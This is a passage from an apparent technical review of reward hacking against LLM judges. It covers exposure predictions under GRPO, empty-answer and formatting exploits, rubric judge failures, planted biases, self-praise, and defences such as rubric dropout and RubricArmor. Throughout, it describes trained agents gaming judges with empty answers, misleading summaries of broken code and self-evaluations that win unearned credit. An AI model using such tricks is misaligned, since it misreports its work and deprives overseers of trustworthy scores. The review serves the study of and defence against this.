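In each of the other four runs, the researchers repeated an earlier run but blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might patch a known flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the agent would exploit first in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. When the rule blocked the pattern that the agent had exploited first in the earlier run, the agent exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the original.

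Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation begins. In the main runs, it began at a step number of about 280 divided by the exposure. By that rule, exploitation of the bare claims in the invented example would begin around step 90, and exploitation of the explanations around step 240 if no other pattern had taken over by then. This is probably because a pattern has to be rewarded a certain number of times before it spreads. In the main runs, the exploited patterns had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by the time exploitation began.

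### Why the agent exploited errors only on hard problems

The agent exploited the judge's errors only on problems that it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. It exploited none on problems that it had solved five to seven times, even though some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4.

GRPO's scoring within groups accounts for much of this difference. The judge gives each of the eight attempts at a problem a score of 1 or 0. If it accepts a share q of them, the advantage of an accepted attempt is

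advantage = (1 − q) / standard deviation = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The 7 appears because this standard deviation divides by one less than the number of attempts. If the judge accepts one attempt out of eight, its advantage is 2.47. If the judge accepts six, each has an advantage of 0.54. An empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts therefore receives about 4.6 times as much reinforcement when the judge rejects the other seven attempts as when it accepts five of them. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of attempts at hard problems and 61% to 67% at easy ones, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much reinforcement on hard problems as on easy ones.

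The attempts that the judge rejects matter too, because they have negative advantages. On average, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the other attempts in the group. Its average advantage is roughly

(false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time, this is +1.0 when q is 20% and −0.1 when q is 65%, so the same error spreads on hard problems and slowly disappears on easy ones. This also explains the one wrong prediction among the ten. The judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems, only slightly above the 26% of the agent's outputs it accepted overall, so training barely reinforced the pattern.

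Multiplying this average advantage by propensity gives a better predictor than exposure (AUROC 0.993), mainly because it gives lower scores to patterns on easy problems. But the hard and easy problems came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference between them.

### When another pattern takes over

Exposure describes the agent before training, so it predicts which error the agent exploits first, but not which one it ends up exploiting. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the other pattern began to spread rapidly 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first did, and had replaced it by step 300. The patterns that replaced the first ones had starting exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46.

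The average-advantage formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the judge accepts bare claims 61% of the time and unsupported explanations 90% of the time. Once bare claims fill nearly every group, q is also about 61%, and the average advantage of another bare claim is zero. An explanation has an average advantage of about +0.6, so explanations spread if the agent still produces any. In one run it had stopped producing them, and bare claims remained dominant. In every run with a takeover, the later pattern had the higher false-positive rate. Testing the judge alone may therefore predict which errors the agent exploits late in a long run better than it predicts which ones the agent exploits first.

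### A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit

Lyu and colleagues also trained against the two judges from Huang and colleagues' puzzle. The fine-tuned judge was again more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9% compared with 93.3%. But on hard problems, the agent exploited it in all three runs and the off-the-shelf judge in only one. Both sets of runs started from the same versions of the agent, so the agent was initially just as likely to produce each exploit under either judge. However, the fine-tuned judge accepted lone symbols on 63% of problems and bare opening phrases on 61%, while the off-the-shelf judge accepted them on 13% and 37%. An accuracy test on ordinary answers would not reveal this difference, because ordinary answers almost never take these forms.

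The comparison does not show that fine-tuning caused the weakness, because only the fine-tuned judge saw the question. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving out the question can greatly reduce errors of this kind.

A highly accurate judge can also go unexploited. The agent never exploited a third judge, xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. xVerify was 98.5% accurate and accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. When Huang and colleagues trained against a larger version of xVerify, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

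### Exploits that researchers found by accident

The agents in Lyu and colleagues' experiments had learned the bad behaviours from planted examples, but in other cases the agent came across the judge's error without them.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* began with a failed training run. Zhao and colleagues were training a 7-billion-parameter model to answer reasoning questions, with a 72-billion-parameter judge comparing its answers to reference answers. Partway through, the model's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence rose sharply. When the researchers gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, it answered 94% of them with the same short opening phrase and the rest with similar phrases. The judge accepted about 90% of these empty answers. The run used REINFORCE, an older reinforcement-learning method, and collapsed despite a KL penalty, so this kind of collapse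 is not limited to GRPO or to small judges. Many solutions start with such a phrase, so the model may only have had to learn to stop there.

Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty answers on a range of judges. False-positive rates reached 54% for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Larger judges were not reliably safer, since Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more empty answers than those with 7 and 14 billion. These models are now old, but Lyu and colleagues found that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2026 accepted a single symbol as the answer to 85% of problems, although another Qwen model from the same year accepted almost no empty answers.

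To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 worked solutions off after the first sentence and labelled the fragments as wrong. They then fine-tuned new judges on these fragments and 160,000 ordinary grading examples.

| 7-billion-parameter judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the ordinary examples only | 1.1% | 11.5% |
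| Fine-tuned on the ordinary examples and the fragments | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the average improvement came from the ordinary examples, but the fragments removed much of the remaining error in the worst cases. Agreement with human graders hardly changed. The researchers tested the repaired judges only on fixed inputs and did not train a new agent against them. A developer should want that training test before relying on the repair, because in some runs blocking one pattern led the agent to another.

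*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) reports a subtler exploit in one of 16 training runs. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the reference answers. The share of answers that GPT-4o accepted changed little for 400 steps, then rose from about 30% to 95% over the next few hundred. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions the model had never trained on, the share rose from about 5% to 95%. The model had learned to arrange its answers under headings, with bullet points, bold text and invented background sections.

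According to the post's summary, 6.7% of the "correct" SimpleQA answers contained the reference answer, but in its table 6.7% is the share of all answers to 150 questions at the end of training. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of these answers, and 85% of the accepted ones did not contain the reference answer. Su does not explain why the acceptance rate was so far below the earlier 95%. Either way, the model had not improved, since 8% of its answers contained the reference answer before training.

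GPT-4o gave 95% to 97% of the answers the same grade in five repeated gradings, so noise can't explain the result. Adding headings and bullet points to answers from other runs raised their acceptance rate by 7 to 13 points. Su told the model that reformatted these answers to leave their content unchanged but doesn't report checking whether it did, so changes in content may account for part of this gain.

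Eleven other runs in the same set used this judge for some or all of their reward, and none of them exploited its bias towards formatting. Su later gave the judge a much shorter prompt and has not seen the problem since. This is weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it, because only 1 of the 12 earlier runs had the problem.

An agent can also start exploiting a judge almost immediately if it already often does what the judge rewards. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a model to predict the next line of a conversation, with a judge scoring how well each prediction matched what the person really said. The judge's scores rose steadily from the start as the predictions became wordier and more accommodating. Human raters preferred the model's line to the real one 36.5% of the time before training and never after it.

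### What a measurement at the start leaves out

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 training runs on programming problems whose tests contained known loopholes. The runs did not use an LLM judge. The study recorded the step at which half of a model's outputs were hacks, and found that models that hacked more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. If a loophole is rewarded every time the model uses it, its exposure is how often the model uses it at the start. The result therefore suggests that exposure may be a poor way to compare models or training set-ups, even if it ranks the errors within a single run well.

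The training set-up also had a large effect on when hacking began. Making more attempts per problem could make hacking start earlier, much as drawing more outputs in best-of-n makes a rare error more likely to appear. Training on easy problems before hard ones also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems come late in training, when hacks face little competition from correct attempts. Wang and colleagues planted biases in judges that score against rubrics. They also found that agents exploited some biases much sooner than others, and they link the differences to how closely each bias is tied to the task.

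Lyu and colleagues' evidence is also limited to one small model, one type of mathematics problem and 14 patterns known in advance. A larger model might find errors that nobody listed. The researchers also picked additional judges that were vulnerable enough to test. Their runs lasted 300 steps, while Huang and colleagues' model and Su's began exploiting their judges only after 400. The lack of exploitation in the three runs with no planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence that none would appear in longer training.

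### Measuring exposure for misleading summaries of code

Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues studied agents that submit code with a summary. To calculate exposure for such an agent, a developer would first have to define kinds of misleading summary, such as one that reports the passing tests and omits a failing one. The agent's propensity for each kind is the share of its attempts, before optimisation, that combine that kind of summary with broken code. The developer can use hidden tests to identify broken code and the session record to identify misleading summaries. Yang and colleagues found that 37% of work reports contained an unfaithful claim, but this figure doesn't measure the propensity because it covers unfaithful claims of every kind and doesn't separate working code from broken code.

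The false-positive rate is the share of these attempts that the judge accepts. It is harder to interpret for code than for empty answers, because a judge also accepts some broken patches with plain summaries. To isolate the summary's effect, the developer would need to show the judge the same broken patches with plain and with misleading summaries and compare the acceptance rates. Repeating the comparison with correct patches would show whether training is likely to reinforce that style of summary for them too. If the judge returns a score from 0 to 10, the developer would compare average scores instead.

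Suppose 10% of attempts combine a misleading summary with broken code, and the judge accepts 40% of them. At 256 attempts per step, the exposure is 10.2. That is far above 1.92, but that figure applies to one small model solving mathematics problems and is not a safety limit for other agents. Whether the misleading summaries spread would also depend on how the judge scores the other attempts in each group. They would tend to become more common on bugs where the judge accepts 20% of all attempts, and less common on bugs where it accepts 60%. The developer therefore also needs the judge's acceptance rate for each level of difficulty.

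Measuring how often an agent produces a rare kind of summary takes many outputs. A behaviour that appears in only 0.75% of outputs can have an exposure of 1.92 if the judge always accepts it. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 outputs to measure each propensity, enough to contain about 30 examples of such a behaviour, whereas 200 coding attempts would contain only one or two. Propensities also change during training, and a rewritten prompt can change them in a single step, so the developer would have to keep measuring them.

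## When the judge scores against a rubric

A rubric breaks one large judgement into many small ones, so a developer can see which criteria a low-scoring patch failed. But an agent can still raise its score without improving its work if the judge misjudges a criterion or the rubric omits one that matters.

### From criteria to a reward

The weighted share of criteria met works as a score when every criterion describes something desirable. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that allows penalties too. A criterion with a negative weight describes something undesirable, and the agent earns credit by avoiding it:

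reward = (Σ wᵢgᵢ over positive criteria + Σ |wᵢ|(1 − gᵢ) over negative criteria) / Σ |wᵢ|

Here gᵢ is 1 if the judge marks criterion i as met and 0 otherwise, so the reward runs from 0 to 1. A rubric for the date bug might have three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Accepts 29 February in leap years | +3 |
| Explains the cause of the crash | +1 |
| Deletes or weakens an existing test | −2 |

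A patch that corrects the leap-year rule, explains nothing and leaves the tests alone scores (3 + 0 + 2)/6, or 0.83. A patch that explains the crash but silently records 28 February instead scores (0 + 1 + 2)/6, or 0.5. An empty patch scores 0.33 because it deletes no tests. That initial 0.33 has no effect on GRPO's advantages.

Now suppose the summary of the 28 February patch incorrectly states that the function accepts 29 February, and the judge credits the patch with doing so. The patch scores 1.0 and beats the real fix. This is a judge failure, because the patch did not meet that criterion.

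A different patch might treat every fourth year as a leap year. It would accept 29 February in every leap year, but also in 1900, which was not one. If the patch comes with an explanation of the crash and leaves the tests unchanged, even a perfect judge has to give it 1.0, because the rubric omits any criterion for dates the function should reject.

### Training against a weak and a strong judge

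Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured judge failure and rubric omission separately. Like the other training experiments in this section, theirs used text answers, not code. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. The four main runs paired each judge with each subject and used the same training settings.

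A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agent's answers against the same rubrics as the training judge, but its scores were not used in the reward. Any gap between the panel's scores and the training judge's therefore came from how they applied the rubrics.

To track judge failure, the researchers graded answers to 300 test questions every 25 training steps. They listed the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated

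exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the whole panel rejects those with weights of 3 and 1, the rate is 4/8, or 50%. A criterion that only two panel members reject doesn't count, which keeps the estimate conservative.

| Run | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
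|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 92% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise under the weak medical judge, so the problem was not limited to small agents.

A rising exploitation rate does not by itself mean that the agent wins more false credits. If the judge wrongly credited 39 new criteria in every interval while the number of genuine ones fell from 61 to 21, the rate would also rise from 39% to 65%. The scores are better evidence. The weak judge's score kept climbing until about the end of training, while the panel's score in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450.

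Some of the 15% to 28% may be the panel's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on a separate set of answers, and the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. The weak judge agreed with the experts less than any of the other judges did.

The medical agents also answered 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The score of the agent trained against the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper says the agent lost 25% of its gain, but the listed scores give about 20%. The later training was mostly wasted, but the agent still finished well above its starting score. The agent trained against the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

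*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper fall. The team trained Qwen3-8B against rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a reference judge on questions with different rubrics. In medicine, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In science, the reference judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. By then, every science answer hit the length limit, and late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Optimising against an LLM judge can therefore produce the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models.

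### Three mistakes that judges repeat

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their four runs. GPT-5.4 described how each mistake happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions, so the shares below are approximate. The examples use the date bug to illustrate the three kinds of mistake.

| Mistake | Share | What it might look like for a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a criterion when only part of it is met | 36.0% | The criterion requires a fix and a test, and the judge accepts the fix alone |
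| Treating something unstated as if it were stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires an explanation of the crash, and the judge works one out from the diff |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion requires a test of 29 February, and the judge accepts a test of any date |

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were nearly the same and barely changed during training. The agent produced more answers that came close to meeting a criterion, but apparently did not discover new kinds of trick.

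The grading instructions already required the judges to give credit for a multi-part criterion only if the answer met every part, so repeating this more firmly would probably not help much. Splitting each multi-part criterion into separate criteria removes the need for the instruction.

### A warning signal that needs no second judge

Running three large models on every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of trouble in the agent's own probabilities. They put the rubric into the agent's instructions and had it write ten answers to each question. They then measured how probable the agent found each answer with the rubric in its instructions and without it:

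gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

Mahmoud and colleagues define the self-internalization gap as the average log-probability per token without the rubric minus the average with it. If the average is −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means that the agent answers more as it would if it had read the rubric.

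Within each of the four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, close to when the panel's score peaked, while the judge's own score gave no sign that training should stop. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across three sizes of agent, stopping where the gap was closest to zero gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best. Stopping at the training judge's highest score gave one between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best. The gap was therefore the better guide to when to stop, although the difference in panel score was small.

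In the same test, the untrained medical agent could already meet most of the criteria when its instructions included the rubric. It scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the best score it reached without the rubric after training against the weak judge.

The gap measures how closely the agent follows the rubric, so it cannot reveal what the rubric omits. An agent that faithfully learns an incomplete rubric will appear to have no problem.

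### What the rubrics left out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for omissions by comparing the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical agent trained with the strong judge. The panel's three models judged each pair with the rubric and again without it. They preferred the trained agent on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

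| Rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Original model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to things it should avoid, such as false statements. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the agent met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

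Longer answers also contained more false claims. But when the researchers compared answers to the same question from different stages of training, those that met more of the "contain" criteria did not have a higher proportion of false claims. Much of the increase in errors seems to come from the agent saying more. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test the explanation by training on a rebalanced rubric.

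Another reason for caution is that the instructions for judging without the rubric were not neutral. They listed conciseness among the qualities to rate and required judges to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one. A developer who wanted exhaustive answers might prefer the rubric's scores, but the fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a difference in preference.

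On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. A likely reason for the smaller fall is that answers to these questions grew less in length, by about two thirds. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics are also better balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid, but this can't explain the difference because the agent never trained on those rubrics and the judges did not see them.

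A coding rubric could have the same imbalance. Criteria such as "adds a test", "documents the change" and "handles invalid input" all reward longer patches. Raghavendra and colleagues' rubrics for bug fixes also reward small edits, which should help. But those rubrics were used to choose among finished patches, which puts less optimisation pressure on a rubric than a long training run does.

### Planting a bias and watching the agent find it

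An ordinary judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to say which of them an agent exploited. Wang and colleagues, who write a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, got around this by adding a known bias to the reward:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

The clean score comes from an ordinary judge applying the rubric. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The researchers tried four features: particular words, a particular format, blessings, and the model's praise for its own answer. For each feature, they trained Qwen3-4B separately on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions, for a total of eight runs. The clean score stands in for true quality, although its judge, Qwen3.5-27B, must have its own biases.

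In six of the eight runs, the agent learned to exploit the planted bias. Wang and colleagues dated the onset to the first step at which the reward had diverged from the clean score and the planted feature was also common among the highest-scoring answers. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

| Tasks | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
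|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Medicine | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio measures how closely a feature accompanied good work in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It divides the odds that a successful answer had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. If 20% of successful answers and 33% of unsuccessful ones praised themselves, the ratio would be about 0.5. Features with higher ratios took hold sooner, probably because rewarding good answers also made those features more common, which raised their exposure. This pattern comes from only six runs, and the ratio doesn't cover the two in which no hacking appeared. Wang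 and colleagues suggest that the agent produced the features in those two runs too rarely to discover the bonus.

Once hacking began, most of the planted features spread quickly. The format bias spread more slowly, which the researchers traced to the model being less able to produce the format. When they asked the untrained model directly for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and each of the other three at least 95% of the time. Changing the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0 did not alter this pattern.

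Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most harm. The untrained model scored 31.7 on the instruction-following benchmark and 42.8 on the medical one, and training on the clean score alone raised these to 33.3 and 47.4. The self-praising agents finished below the untrained model on both. In the medical runs, the agents that learned to add blessings or favoured words still improved slightly, though less than they would have with a clean reward. Another LLM judge might not have detected the damage. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an LLM compares pairs of answers, the self-praising agent from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, while the agent trained without a planted bias scored 8.5.

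Wang and colleagues also built a detector, an LLM agent that searches the training logs for the start of hacking. It has access to the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bias term. The best version compared early answers with late ones, then narrowed the range, and dated the onset to within 20 steps on average. General coding agents were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure how often the detectors would raise a false alarm.

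### Models that grade themselves in their answers

Self-praise also appears when nobody has deliberately rewarded it. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to follow complex instructions, using generated rubrics and a judge trained to apply them. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the models began adding stray material and long evaluations of their own work to their answers, which led the judge to credit criteria the answers had not met.

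This is the closest rubric case to a coding agent's summary, because the agent put a favourable account of its work in the material the judge was grading. A judge of text answers can resist such an account more easily. If an answer claims to contain exactly three examples, for instance, the judge can count them. A judge that reads a patch and a claim that all date tests pass can't check that claim without trustworthy test output.

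He and colleagues responded by adding criteria that penalise this behaviour. Whether such a penalty works depends on its weight and on how reliably the judge applies it. Suppose a self-evaluation leads the judge to credit an unmet criterion of weight 3 in 40% of cases, which gains the agent 1.2 points on average before normalisation. A penalty of weight 2 that the judge applies 90% of the time subtracts 1.8 points on average, so self-evaluation lowers the agent's score. If the judge applied the penalty only half the time, it would subtract 1.0 and the agent would still gain 0.2 points.

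The full training method raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on the paper's own benchmark by 6.7 points. That gain also reflects the generated rubrics and the trained judge, so it does not isolate the effect of the added criteria. Someone also has to know about a trick before writing a criterion against it, and Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that writing such criteria takes work.

### What a stronger judge buys

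The most direct remedy for judge failure is a better judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.4 rated overall quality without a rubric. Quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, but by only 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. Quality still fell because the strong judge was applying the same incomplete rubrics.

Cost is the other obstacle. The reference judge in *Rubric Dropout* cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge, and in GRPO the judge has to grade every attempt. A developer can more easily afford a strong judge for periodic checks than for the reward.

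### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

Yang, Guo and colleagues kept the cheap judge and changed the reward. At each training step, their method removes a random share of the criteria, keeps at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all attempts at a question in that step on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. A heading that satisfies "well organised" adds nothing to the reward on steps where that criterion has been removed.

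Randomly removing criteria does not change which attempts come out ahead on average, but it makes some leads less reliable. Suppose two patches each beat a third by 4 points, one by meeting a single criterion of weight 4 and the other by meeting four criteria of weight 1. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the single-criterion lead and 1 point for the four-criterion lead. Training on noisier rewards tends to be slower, so shortcuts that satisfy one heavy criterion should spread more slowly than broad improvements. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have established it.

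| Agent | Subject | Reference score without dropout | Change with about 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Medicine | 28.2% | +2.0 |
| 8 billion parameters | Science | 50.4% | +7.0 |
| 4 billion parameters | Medicine | 23.2% | +3.0 |
| 4 billion parameters | Science | 41.6% | +2.1 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Medicine | 16.3% | 0.0 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Science | 34.4% | +3.4 |

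These scores are averages over steps 400 to 600, after hacking had set in. The evidence that dropout helps is stronger for science than for medicine. The largest gain in medicine was 3 points, for the 4-billion-parameter agent, but when the researchers repeated that run, the agent scored 23.1%, no better than without dropout. The other results in the table come from single runs.

Dropout also slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. The largest science agent still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were nearly the same, so a developer who could recognise the peak and stop there would gain little from dropout. Removing about 60% of the criteria made the medical agent slightly worse than removing none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

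Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward an explanation of the bug, and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and removed each group as a unit, which raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Neither version can add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

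### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find omissions before an agent does. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model has written for a question and repeats the following steps for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and names the defect.
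2. A judge applies the rubric. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A separate quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

In one of the paper's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name, and the repaired one also checks the location. For the date bug, a good attacker might submit the patch that accepts 29 February 1900, and the repair would add a criterion for dates the function should reject.

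The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine test sets, rubrics written in a single pass ranked the pairs correctly 70.1% of the time, and repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time. The best competing method reached 74.0%. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing actual bad answers, accuracy was 71.7%. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

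They then trained three models on 2,000 everyday questions, using rubrics from five methods. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for answer length or style. One 3-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with RubricArmor's rubrics, and to 18.2% with rubrics written in a single pass. Because padding and formatting are common ways to exploit a judge, Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this "indirect evidence" of less reward hacking. Unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, they did not measure wrongly credited criteria during training.

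The attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer all use the same model, so a defect that this model cannot detect will probably survive every round. The repair also happens only once, before training starts. Rewriting a judge's rubric during optimisation raises different problems, covered in "When the optimiser rewrites prompts or the agent's own code".

The two test sets that contained code, out of nine, had some of the smaller gains. Accuracy rose from 69.2% to 72.6% on one and from 69.0% to 71.7% on the other, compared with a rise from 70.6% to 83.3% on one set of mathematics problems. In both code sets, the judge compared finished answers by reading them. A repaired rubric can include a criterion about 29 February 1900, but the judge still has to work out from the text whether the patch meets it.

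## When the optimiser rewrites prompts or the agent's own code

A prompt-rewriting loop runs the agent on a set of tasks, scores the results, has another language model propose an edit to the agent's instructions, and keeps the edit if the score rises.

Suppose the judge gives an agent an average of 6.8 on 50 bugs like the date bug. The model that writes the edits reads the low-scoring attempts and the judge's comments, including several about summaries that don't explain the crash. It could add either "find the cause of the crash before changing any code" or "open the summary by naming the root cause with confidence" to the agent's prompt. If the first line raises the average to 7.2 and the second to 7.4, a loop that tries both keeps the second, even though the agent can follow it without investigating the crash.

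### Edits are easy to read but hard to predict

A developer can read both lines, see which one is suspicious and delete it without disturbing the rest of the prompt. Restoring an earlier copy of a model's weights is also easy, but it undoes everything the model has learned since, good and bad. However, a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, while a misleading explanation in a single conversation may spoil only one, as Wahi points out in comparing weights, selection and prompts.

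A developer can't tell what an edit will do just by reading it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an agent whose prompt included an instruction to read a reference file. When Wahi ran the agent without file access, it kept trying to open the file, and four test cases timed out. Two of the four were fixed by adding a line further down the prompt instructing the agent not to use file tools when it had none. Almost the same instruction fixed all four when it was placed at the top of the section with a note that it overrode the others.

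Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) compared their prompt-rewriting method, PrefPO, with an older one, TextGrad, on 148 instruction-following tasks. In PrefPO, one LLM compares the outputs of two prompts and a second rewrites the losing prompt. The first LLM never sees the prompts, so the way a prompt describes itself can't influence the comparison. TextGrad rewrites a prompt in response to written criticism. The success rates were similar, 82.4% for PrefPO and 84.5% for TextGrad, and didn't show how often the prompts gamed the evaluation criteria instead of satisfying them. A separate LLM judge found that 37% of PrefPO's prompts and 86% of TextGrad's did so, though the researchers checked this judge only with a preliminary human evaluation. TextGrad's prompts can also be much longer, which makes them harder to review. On one task, its prompt was 4,002 characters long and PrefPO's was 350.

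### Scores that rise through revision alone

Two papers from 2024 examined reward hacking in loops where a model repeatedly revises a single piece of text while its weights stay fixed. In *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Alexander Pan and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. Toxicity was a side effect, since the engagement score was not meant to measure it.

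In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan and colleagues (2024) compared an LLM judge's scores with human scores for successive drafts of 23 college application essays. GPT-3.5 acted as both judge and author, using separate prompts. In each of five rounds, the judge commented on the essay and scored it from 1 to 10, and the author rewrote it. Three human annotators then graded each version using the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

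The judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. After that, the judge's scores rose well above the annotators' and levelled off, while the annotators' scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. For depth, detail and style, the annotators saw no further improvement after the first rewrite, or saw the essays get worse.

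Pan and colleagues suggest that because the author and the judge are the same model, they share blind spots and drift towards text that both misjudge. This explanation fits badly with their finding that another copy of the judge, which scored each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and comments, gave scores close to the annotators'. That copy had the same blind spots, so the conversation itself probably inflated the scores, perhaps because the judge gave credit for edits that followed its advice. The gap between judge and annotators was also no longer statistically significant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. With GPT-4 in both roles, the gap was smaller and the annotators' scores rose in the later rounds.

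These models are old, but the remedy is easy to apply. A developer can have a fresh copy of the judge score each candidate without the conversation history. This would remove score inflation caused by the conversation, but not bias that affects all of the judge's scores.

### Ten suites in production

Wahi ran prompt-rewriting loops in commercial use for several months in 2026 and recorded eleven ways the scores were misleading. The evidence comes from ten test suites, nine on contracts and other legal or commercial documents and one on the quality of 54 code directories.

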